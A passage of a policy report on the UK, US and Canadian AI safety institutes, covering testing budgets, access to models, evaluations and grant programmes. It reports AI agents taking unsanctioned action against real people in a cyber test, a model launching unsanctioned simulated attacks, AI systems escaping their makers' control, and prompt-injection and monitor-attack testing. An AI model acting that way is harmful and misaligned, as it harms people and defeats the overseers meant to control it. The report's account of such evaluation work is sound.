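| 200 million | 100 billion | $500,000 |
| 1 billion | 500 billion | $2.5 million |

Until late 2025, a low token limit did little harm because models lost track of the task or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly prolonged failed attempts. The AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security company, found that this had changed for cyber tasks since November 2025, and that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens.

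AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of larger token allowances in several fields. Raising the allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the single cyber tasks in AISI's set took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly reported that the models could not take over the network.

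A low token limit cuts off long tasks first, and these are often the ones that worry governments. In software and cyber tests, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A model uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. The best models could complete cyber tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million.

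Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap can hide progress from one generation to the next. AISI estimated the rate of progress over the past year with both allowances and found it about 60% higher with the larger one. AISI's July comparison of open and closed models allowed only 2.5 million tokens for each task, which may have made the two groups look closer than they were.

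On a benchmark of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual token allowance. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails. AISI is now trying to find the smallest allowance that still gives an informative result for each kind of test, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Both would save a lot of money if they worked.

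### Fewer attempts and wider margins

A tester who wants longer runs on the same budget can cut the number of attempts. In the example, $50,000 buys ten attempts at each task with 20 million tokens per attempt, or one attempt with 200 million. The single long attempt may reveal an ability that the short ones miss, but it shows almost nothing about how reliable that ability is.

The margin of error on a single task shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. If a model succeeds half the time, ten attempts give a 95% margin of about 31 percentage points in either direction. Forty attempts reduce it to about 15 points, and a hundred to about 10. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts and raises the cost proportionally.

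In AISI's tests, the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the newer version in six. With so few attempts, the first result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and the second with 31% to 83% (95% Wilson intervals). These ranges overlap widely, so on this evidence alone the newer version might have just been luckier. Its success on Cooling Tower strengthens the case for a real improvement.

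Large differences take fewer attempts to detect. On Zero Energy, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra were enough to distinguish it clearly from the older control model. Extra attempts are most useful where the result is still in doubt. AISI has released a tool for this, optstop, which keeps running a test while uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Public computers and safe test environments

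In 2023 the government promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a network of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. These machines are useful for running open-weight models, training small models for experiments and studying how models work inside. They cannot run GPT-6.2 Astra or Mythos 5.1, because the developers keep the weights and run the models on computers they control. For closed models, the institute has to buy tokens or persuade the developer to supply them, so extra public computing reduces its dependence on companies for only part of its research.

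Testing also requires an environment that can safely contain the model. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests in August after AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most evaluation that week. The pause overlapped with the access dispute, so for most of September AISI could not have run those tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had supplied the model.

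### A legal right to test, or continued goodwill

The obvious response to the dispute is a law that gives AISI the right to test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change the present position. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures announced with that promise would not give AISI a right of access to models. The government will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect essential services and improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

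An access law would help most against a company that wanted to sell in Britain but preferred not to be tested. The UK could make early testing a condition of sale, and the developer would then have to weigh the British market against the inconvenience. This condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. If the US government banned the export of a model that British law required the developer to submit for testing, the developer would have to break one country's rules. It would most likely obey the US government, because it has far more to lose there.

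Keeping access voluntary may also get AISI more than a legal duty would, because companies have allowed testing that would be hard to specify in a statute. AISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, and later examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026 its staff were attacking the systems that frontier companies use internally to monitor their own models. A company under a legal duty might work through its lawyers and supply only what the law required.

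A common worry about this arrangement is that a tester who needs a company's goodwill will go easy on it. AISI's record on this is fairly reassuring. On 28 September, during the dispute, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. However, outsiders still cannot tell what the institute decides not to publish.

The dispute gives some support to both sides. Access that depended on goodwill was lost without warning, and the models affected had the strongest cyber abilities of any Anthropic had released. But a minister restored access by negotiation within weeks, much faster than Parliament could have passed a law, and the obstacle he removed was in Washington, where British law has no force. Legislation would be useful if companies were reluctant to give access. If the American government is reluctant, the UK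 needs an agreement with it, and no published agreement so far guarantees early access.

### Best practice and private assurance

AISI could also reduce its dependence on early access by doing more work that does not require it. On 12 October, the day Narayan confirmed that testing had resumed, the institute set out plans to help developers agree on good technical practice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives a different reason for the change: risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and existing methods of managing them have fallen behind. The institute does not seek to make the resulting practices compulsory, but hopes they will later inform formal standards.

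Such advice stays useful for longer than a test score. If AISI worked out how a company should contain a model during training, the lesson would also apply to the next model, even if AISI had no access to it. The plan still depends on the developers, who know most about their own training and must choose to follow the advice. AISI also argues that they should listen because it has tested their models for three years. If it lost access for long, its advice would increasingly be based on old systems.

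Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to also support private assurance. They propose that the government keep developing Inspect until it becomes the industry's standard tool, which would lower costs for new testing firms. AISI would also help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) would accredit the firms that met them, giving public buyers a list of suppliers.

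The proposal has several attractions. Other national institutes already use Inspect. A hospital or an energy company can have its AI product tested through ordinary commercial access, so the White House would have little opportunity to interrupt the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also cite a government estimate that by 2030, if properly supported, the British assurance industry could reach a value of almost £20 billion a year. The industry now adds a little over £1 billion a year to the economy, so the estimate is optimistic and a weak basis for deciding what AISI should do.

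Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that the change would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. That warning also applies to their own proposal, because the people who could write requirements for testing firms are largely the same people who build cyber ranges and look for jailbreaks. Private firms would mostly test products that their clients already use or plan to buy. They could tell a hospital whether its new system was reliable, but ministers would still need AISI, and a developer's consent, to find out what an unreleased model can do.

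## The US centre: national-security testing on ten million dollars a year

The US centre already has early access to the strongest American models, which the UK institute had to win back in October 2026. It receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story. It is a small unit inside NIST and cannot order a company to submit a model. It is still the main civilian tester of American frontier models, largely because the developers agreed to let it test them.

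### Agreements with five developers

Companies first agreed to share details of their models with the centre under President Biden, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It announced its first research and testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, MeriTalk reported. President Trump's AI policy began with the repeal of Biden's detailed executive orders on AI, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute, re-establishing it under a new name in June 2025 and making it the government's main point of contact for companies that want their commercial AI systems tested.

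On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they build on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk takes the renegotiated partnerships to be those with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the three May agreements as the renegotiated ones. By that date, five large American developers had agreed to government testing.

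The agreements cover tests before a model's release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. NIST expects them to encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily. It also wants them to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and of the state of international competition in AI.

Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. In tests for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, staff measured the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the developers' monitoring programs switched off. The models still had the refusals they learned in training, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

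Much of the expertise comes from elsewhere in government. The centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies who regularly give it feedback, and evaluators from across government can take part in the tests. This is sensible for a small centre, which could not hire a specialist for every kind of weapon and attack. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments (computer systems cleared for secret information). There, a weapons specialist can ask a model questions that would reveal secrets if they passed through ordinary commercial computers, although nobody outside government can check the results.

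By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This figure is hard to compare with the UK institute's count of models because it may include several tests of the same model.

The industry has supported the centre's role. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that the centre was the right place for this work and that the federal government should lead it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Voluntary testing by one federal body would presumably suit the companies better than separate requirements in each state.

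### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

One of the centre's most detailed public evaluations is of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). Staff ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked their setup by reproducing one of the company's published scores. They then compared it with three American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the three. They included GPT-5.4 mini mainly to compare costs, because it was the only American model of similar price and ability.

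| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: capture-the-flag challenges | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software: fixing real code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software: rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science: olympiad and doctoral problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
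| Science: graduate-level questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics: three contests | 96–97% | 90–93% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

All four models scored so highly on the mathematics contests that the results hardly separate them. The gaps are much wider on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two benchmarks whose tasks the developers were least likely to have used in training. The centre built PortBench and keeps it private, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks in this set.

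To combine the results into one figure, staff used an approach based on item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. It assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each task, choosing the values that best fit the record of successes and failures:

**probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

The centre reports a model's ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean about ten times the odds of solving a given task. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749, with margins of error between 27 and 46 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds, so it would solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

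The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, because it performed much like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. The centre's estimate deserves more trust because the centre fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which ones to include in its technical report.

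The eight-month figure has weaknesses. All five fields count equally, but cyber and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, and staff estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber score from part of that benchmark. The evaluation also did not measure how much the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although these risks are part of the centre's remit. On single cyber tasks, the UK institute estimated the model's lag at only about five months.

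Token limits add another uncertainty. The centre allowed one million "weighted" tokens for each cyber task, counting each token the model wrote as one and each token it reread as 0.02. An agent rereads its earlier work at almost every step, so the real limit could be many times higher than one million tokens, though it may still have been too low for the longest tasks.

The results on cost were less favourable to American companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where staff could compare them. The difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, counting only tasks that both models solved. In 2025 the centre had found that DeepSeek's earlier models trailed American ones on cost, performance and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The change is some evidence that,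 at least until May 2026, the centre was willing to publish results that did not favour American products.

### Public reports on Chinese models

Since the centre was renamed in June 2025, all the evaluations of particular models that NIST lists for it have been of Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. One practical reason is that the centre can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer and has none of the developer's secrets to protect.

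These reports can appear quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It found that the model's overall abilities matched those of an American model released about six months earlier. In cyber the gap was only about four months, which agrees with the UK institute's finding on single tasks.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 also covered its safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It held up better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. Staff tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. These results matter less than they would for a closed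 model, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

The joint test of Kimi K3 with the UK institute, also in July, found that the model was still far behind the most capable ones in cyber ability. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran code of their own choice, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers called these results preliminary. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few evaluations, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from this one benchmark.

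American models appear in such reports mainly for comparison. In the centre's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on this benchmark and GLM-5.2 only 21%, though NIST lists no separate report on Mythos Preview. The agreements with developers do add to what the public learns, because the centre could not measure the lead of American models properly without versions that have fewer safeguards. But the published work is lopsided, with long descriptions of the weaknesses of Chinese models and little about the results of the centre's tests of unreleased American ones.

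### The June order and the move towards the White House

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that made early government access to frontier models national policy, though access is still voluntary. It gave the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a similar draft that allowed 90 days.

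The order put other agencies in charge of the most prominent part of the centre's work. Those agencies' assessments may build on the centre's evaluations, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the centre to play a meaningful role because it has so much of the government's technical expertise. The firm also warned that a classified threshold could limit transparency and let officials widen or narrow the reviews without telling the public.

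The centre lacked stable leadership to defend its position. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. An official said the department had always understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head alongside his own job. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November.

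In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and guidance on methods issued under the centre's new name, so AP overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The government has given no public reason for the interruption. The classified process created by the June order may have absorbed work that the centre would otherwise have published, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

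The second renaming followed in the autumn. Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

A change in who directs the staff matters more than the new name. On 12 October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office made the September request to keep new models from the UK institute. The White House was already involved by October, since Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

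AP reported on 8 November that, according to two former officials speaking anonymously, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be a milder form of the October plan or a separate step. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

### Independence and influence

Critics of the arrangement fear that politics will influence decisions on issues like cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told AP the hope is that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts can run such institutions in the public interest. No published evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding, but the public probably wouldn't find out if it did, because the centre publishes so little about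 American models.

Supporters argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. This argument is reasonable, because a warning about an unreleased model is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. Companies also listen to the White House, as the dispute over British access showed.

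There is little sign that the promised money has arrived. In November, AP still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million. The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts different funds, and estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do all its AI-readiness work under the AI Action Plan. Both budget figures are less than a fifth of that estimate.

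The gain in influence is therefore plausible, but most of it would go to the White House, which would hear the centre's findings first and could decide what to do with them. Regular publication would considerably reduce the danger to independence, even if staff still reported to Kratsios and Cairncross, because outsiders could compare the centre's results with those of the UK institute or METR and notice if they began to diverge.

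### What access can achieve on its own

The centre's agreements for access to models have continued through a change of president and the June 2025 renaming, with new terms and more companies. Developers have their own reasons to cooperate with the American government, and these do not depend on who runs the centre or how large it is.

With so little money, the centre has to rely on others for much of what it needs. It runs its agent tests in Inspect, the UK institute's free software, and takes many of its benchmarks from universities and companies. Other agencies lend it specialists through TRAINS. This works well for short, standard tests, but long ones are expensive. The test in the earlier example, with 500 attempts of 200 million tokens each, cost $500,000. Twenty such tests would use up the centre's annual allocation, leaving nothing for staff, unless developers supplied the tokens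 free.

Technical staff can run tests without a permanent director, but the vacancy makes it harder to argue for a larger budget or insist on publishing an inconvenient result. An acting head who also runs the rest of NIST has less time for either, and a White House official who wants to direct the staff meets less resistance.

Private testing can still be useful, because a company can fix a weakness before release without anyone else hearing of it. But American organisations that might be attacked, such as hospitals and banks, get no warning like the one British organisations received after the Zero Energy test, so they cannot prepare for an ability that the centre has found but not disclosed.

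In December 2026 the news outlet Transformer described three proposals in Congress, none of them yet law, that would replace voluntary access with a regulator able to block dangerous models. For now, the administration relies on cooperation. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The centre is an obvious candidate to do so, since it already has agreements with the main developers. But unless the centre publishes its findings, a company could defend a new model by citing a government test whose results nobody outside government has seen.

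## Canada: grants to outside researchers and commissioned projects

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has committed more than half of its first budget to researchers outside government. These researchers generally publish their work, whereas the US centre publishes little about the American models it tests. But grants take months to award and longer to produce results, so they help little when ministers want to know about a model due out next week. In June 2026 the government promised the institute money for evaluations too.

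### An office and two streams

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with an initial C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. A dedicated office in the ministry oversees the research agenda and deals with international partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the institute funds research and informs policy but has no power to regulate.

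The office does little of the research itself. Most of it happens in two streams, which differ in who chooses the questions.

**In the investigator-led stream, researchers propose the projects.** The ministry pays the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit in Toronto, to run the stream. CIFAR issues the calls for proposals, selects the projects and collects the reports. It already knew the country's AI researchers well through the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a programme of research appointments.

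**Projects in the government-directed stream follow the government's own priorities.** The National Research Council (NRC), the federal research agency, carries them out under a memorandum of understanding with the ministry, some with Canadian or foreign partners. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing note for the minister, reports 13 such projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The note gives no budgets or results.

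Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada agreed to pay CIFAR C$27 million between November 2024 and March 2029, which is 54% of the first C$50 million. The other C$23 million has to cover the NRC's projects and the office, but the government does not appear to have published how much each receives. In its record of the CIFAR agreement, the ministry lists new knowledge, collaboration between institutions, information for policymakers, and skilled people who stay in the field as expected results, but does not list testing particular models.

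### How CIFAR awards the money

CIFAR makes two main kinds of award. Catalyst Grants are small, short-term awards for risky ideas that might bring large benefits. Solution Networks support larger teams that must produce something people can use, such as software or a set of rules.

| Award | Projects | Sum for each | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | One year |
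| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | Two years |
| Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$140,000 | Up to two years |

In February 2026, CIFAR also announced grants of C$165,000 each for work on AI alignment, as part of an international scheme led from the UK (CIFAR, 2026).

CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) sets out the rules for the second Catalyst round. Applicants had from 3 October to 14 November 2025 to submit a project description of up to seven pages, with a timetable and a budget. Each project could have one or two leaders, who needed posts at a Canadian university, and the main leader had to be a social scientist or humanities scholar.

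CIFAR's Research Council and outside experts then scored the proposals. Potential benefit to society, which assessors could only forecast, counted for 35% of the score, originality and significance for 25%, the applicants' research record and the project's feasibility for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%. CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight, and announced them on 28 March 2026, nearly six months after the call opened. The recipients must report to CIFAR after a year and again within 45 days of finishing.

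According to Memorial University's notice of a call that closed in April 2026, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), a Solution Network has two co-directors and up to four other members. (CAISI here is the Canadian institute. The US centre had the same initials until its second renaming.) At least one member must come from one of the three national AI institutes, which are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR rejects proposals that mainly seek new knowledge or offer only a technical fix.

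### Deepfakes in court, chemistry robots and Nigerian Pidgin

Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes the first ten projects, which cover a wide range of subjects. Yoshua Bengio is working on a guardrail that would monitor AI agents by looking for the hidden reasons behind their decisions. Gauthier Gidel is automating the search for weaknesses in language models' safeguards. Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safety equipment for autonomous chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Other teams are studying how programmers can keep control of AI-written code and how to stop image generators from memorising private data.

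*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists the second round's eight projects, which come from the social sciences and humanities. One team is working out how to certify AI for particular professional roles. Another will study whether a chatbot's displays of empathy lead to worse medical decisions, and a third is designing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI themselves.

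*CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes the more practical aims of the two Solution Networks. One is building a free tool to help courts spot fake images, videos and documents, since many people in court cannot afford an expert witness. The other is creating the first bias and safety benchmarks for Nigerian Pidgin, a language with more than 140 million speakers that language models often misclassify as offensive English.

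### CIPHER, from call to tool

In the first round of Catalyst grants, Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina received C$100,000 for one year, with support for up to two postdoctoral researchers, for CIPHER, a tool for detecting foreign interference in politics. Applications closed on 27 February 2025, and CIFAR announced the award on 4 June. Taylor and McQuinn planned to combine an AI system that analyses several kinds of media with the judgement of human experts, and then give the tool to civil society groups around the world.

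CIPHER was still under development more than seven months after the award, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). The team does not appear to have published results since then, although the original grant would have run out around mid-2026. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well CIPHER distinguishes a coordinated campaign from ordinary political argument, or how many groups use it.

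The other projects seem to have published little so far either. In January 2026 CIFAR summed up the programme's first year by its inputs, which were C$2.4 million, 12 projects and more than 55 experts. It also highlighted a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading AI models, and work at Mila on safeguards for companion chatbots. Neither matches any of the 12 awards CIFAR had announced by then, so it is unclear how much the programme contributed to either.

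This is a thin record after two years, but calling the programme a failure would be unfair, because academic research often takes longer than a year to reach print and the Solution Networks run until late 2027. CIFAR has also been slow to commit its money. By the end of March 2026, almost a third of the way through the agreement's term, it had announced awards of roughly C$4.5 million, about a sixth of its C$27 million. The C$4.5 million excludes CIFAR's running costs and any later awards.

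### What grants build

These grants most reliably produce trained people. The first Catalyst round alone could support up to 20 postdoctoral researchers, whom CIFAR also brings together as a group of fellows. Some of them may later work for a regulator, an AI company or the institute. Grants also let a government explore many questions cheaply. For C$1 million, less than many evaluation teams would cost to run for a year, Canada funded ten groups, each working on a different problem. It can stop funding those that don't produce useful results.

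Grants do not let a government test a new model within days. In the first Catalyst round, more than three months passed between the deadline and the announcement of the winners. The US centre finished assessing GLM-5.2 only about three weeks after its release. A university group that already had suitable tasks could test a publicly available model just as fast, but its grant commits it to a different subject, and it would rarely have access to a version with reduced safeguards.

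In the second Catalyst round, CIFAR also capped spending on computing at 20% of a project's costs, or C$14,000 a year for a full grant. That is about US$10,000, a fifth of the cost of the US$50,000 evaluation in the earlier example. Most of these projects rely on surveys and experiments with people, so the cap may not affect them, but it is too low to pay for a serious cyber evaluation.

Nicolas Papernot, who directs the CIFAR programme with Catherine Régis, told a webinar in early 2025 that the federal government's C$2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat". He suggested research into cryptographic methods that would make developers bear the cost of testing their own systems, instead of leaving it to regulators and the public. The government has since promised more public computing but, as in the UK, this will help mainly with open-weight models.

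### Dependence on universities and the national institutes

CIFAR could start quickly because Canada already had strong AI research. According to Brooks, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair led or co-led each of the first ten Catalyst projects, and all ten had a leader at Amii, Mila or Vector. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto co-leads one of these projects and also co-directs the network on fake evidence in court. The Research Council's first members came largely from the same three institutes. Outside experts also score proposals, which helps, but in such a small community the assessors will often know the applicants.

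The first round went entirely to established groups, so some of its money may have paid busy people to do more of what they already do. The second round funded a wider range of researchers. Only two of its eight projects name a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and several project leaders work in fields such as psychology and political science.

The national institutes have other demands on their time. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the June 2026 strategy includes C$130 million for turning AI research into commercial products. That is more than twice what the strategy gives the safety institute. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the pressures on Canadian AI research include the cost of computing, competition for staff and a lack of flexible funding for interdisciplinary work.

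This arrangement is more secure than the UK's in one respect. No foreign government can stop a professor in Toronto from studying persuasion by asking a company to withhold a model, and CIFAR's agreement has already outlasted a change of prime minister. The weak point is that individual awards are short. A postdoctoral researcher on a one-year project soon has to look for another job, and if that job is in a different field or on a company's product team, Canada loses much of what it paid for.

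### How close the projects are to frontier risk

In February 2025 the programme's leaders, Papernot and Régis, said that they would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination, rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival. A sceptic could object that a body set up to study the most advanced AI should not spend money on work on Nigerian Pidgin.

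CIFAR's descriptions of the 18 Catalyst projects and two networks support the criticism. None aims to measure how much a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, which are central concerns of the UK and US bodies. The two networks are among the projects furthest from such risks, and they account for C$1.4 million of the first year's C$2.4 million. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian aid-research agency, does share the cost of the Pidgin project.

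In reply, CIFAR can point to its second Catalyst call, which emphasized "leading-edge frontier models" and their effects on society, and to its rule that Solution Network proposals must address the risks of advanced AI. Régis has defended a broad view of AI safety, saying that Canadian researchers are still helping to define what the term means (iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). She and Papernot also argue that people will not adopt AI they do not trust.

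Some of these projects answer questions the testing institutes have left open, which is a better defence of them than the argument from trust. That argument is weak because it would justify research on almost any fault in any AI product. The UK institute measured how far a conversation with a model changes people's political views. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto will survey voters several times to see whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot persuade them more than a single one. Repeated conversations are closer to how people use chatbots. Gidel's automated attacks could help anyone who tests safeguards. Even the court project depends on frontier models, since its tool will have to keep up with each new generation of fakes.

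The Pidgin benchmarks are harder to defend on these grounds because they mostly address unfairness in models people already use, though they may well do more good per dollar than another cyber test. Canada can reasonably leave cyber and biological testing to larger institutes if those institutes share what they find, but nothing in the CIFAR programme so far would replace those findings if they stopped sharing.

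### Another fifty million dollars

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, with a further C$50 million for the institute. The money is to help it track emerging risks, advance technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models", according to the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences in *Federation's response to Canada's new National AI Strategy* (2026). The Prime Minister used almost the same phrase. *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada four days later, uses "transparency evaluations" instead. That could mean checking how open developers are about their models, which is much easier than testing what the models can do. The different wording is probably a slip, but the government has published too little about its plans to confirm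 this.

If the government spreads the new money over five years, it will come to C$10 million a year, or a little over US$7 million. The US centre tests models on a budget of US$10 million, so Canada could afford a modest testing team even after paying for the other two purposes.

There is little public evidence of how the institute has used the money. The government does not appear to have published how the money is divided between the streams, how many evaluation staff the institute has, or any evaluation of a frontier model by the institute alone. In July the institute published its first blog post on its website, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The post gives useful advice on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, but this is work on methods. The government announced the money only in June, so the institute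 has had little time to recruit specialists.

The institute was examining one developer before the strategy appeared. In March 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, met the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not alerted the police, and the shooter had got around the ban with a second account. Altman agreed to set up a direct contact with the national police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In April Solomon said that the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report (iNFOnews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). The report does not seem to have appeared. The protocols are presumably the company's rules for handling dangerous users, which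 the institute can review without testing a model.

### Cohere and the British partnership

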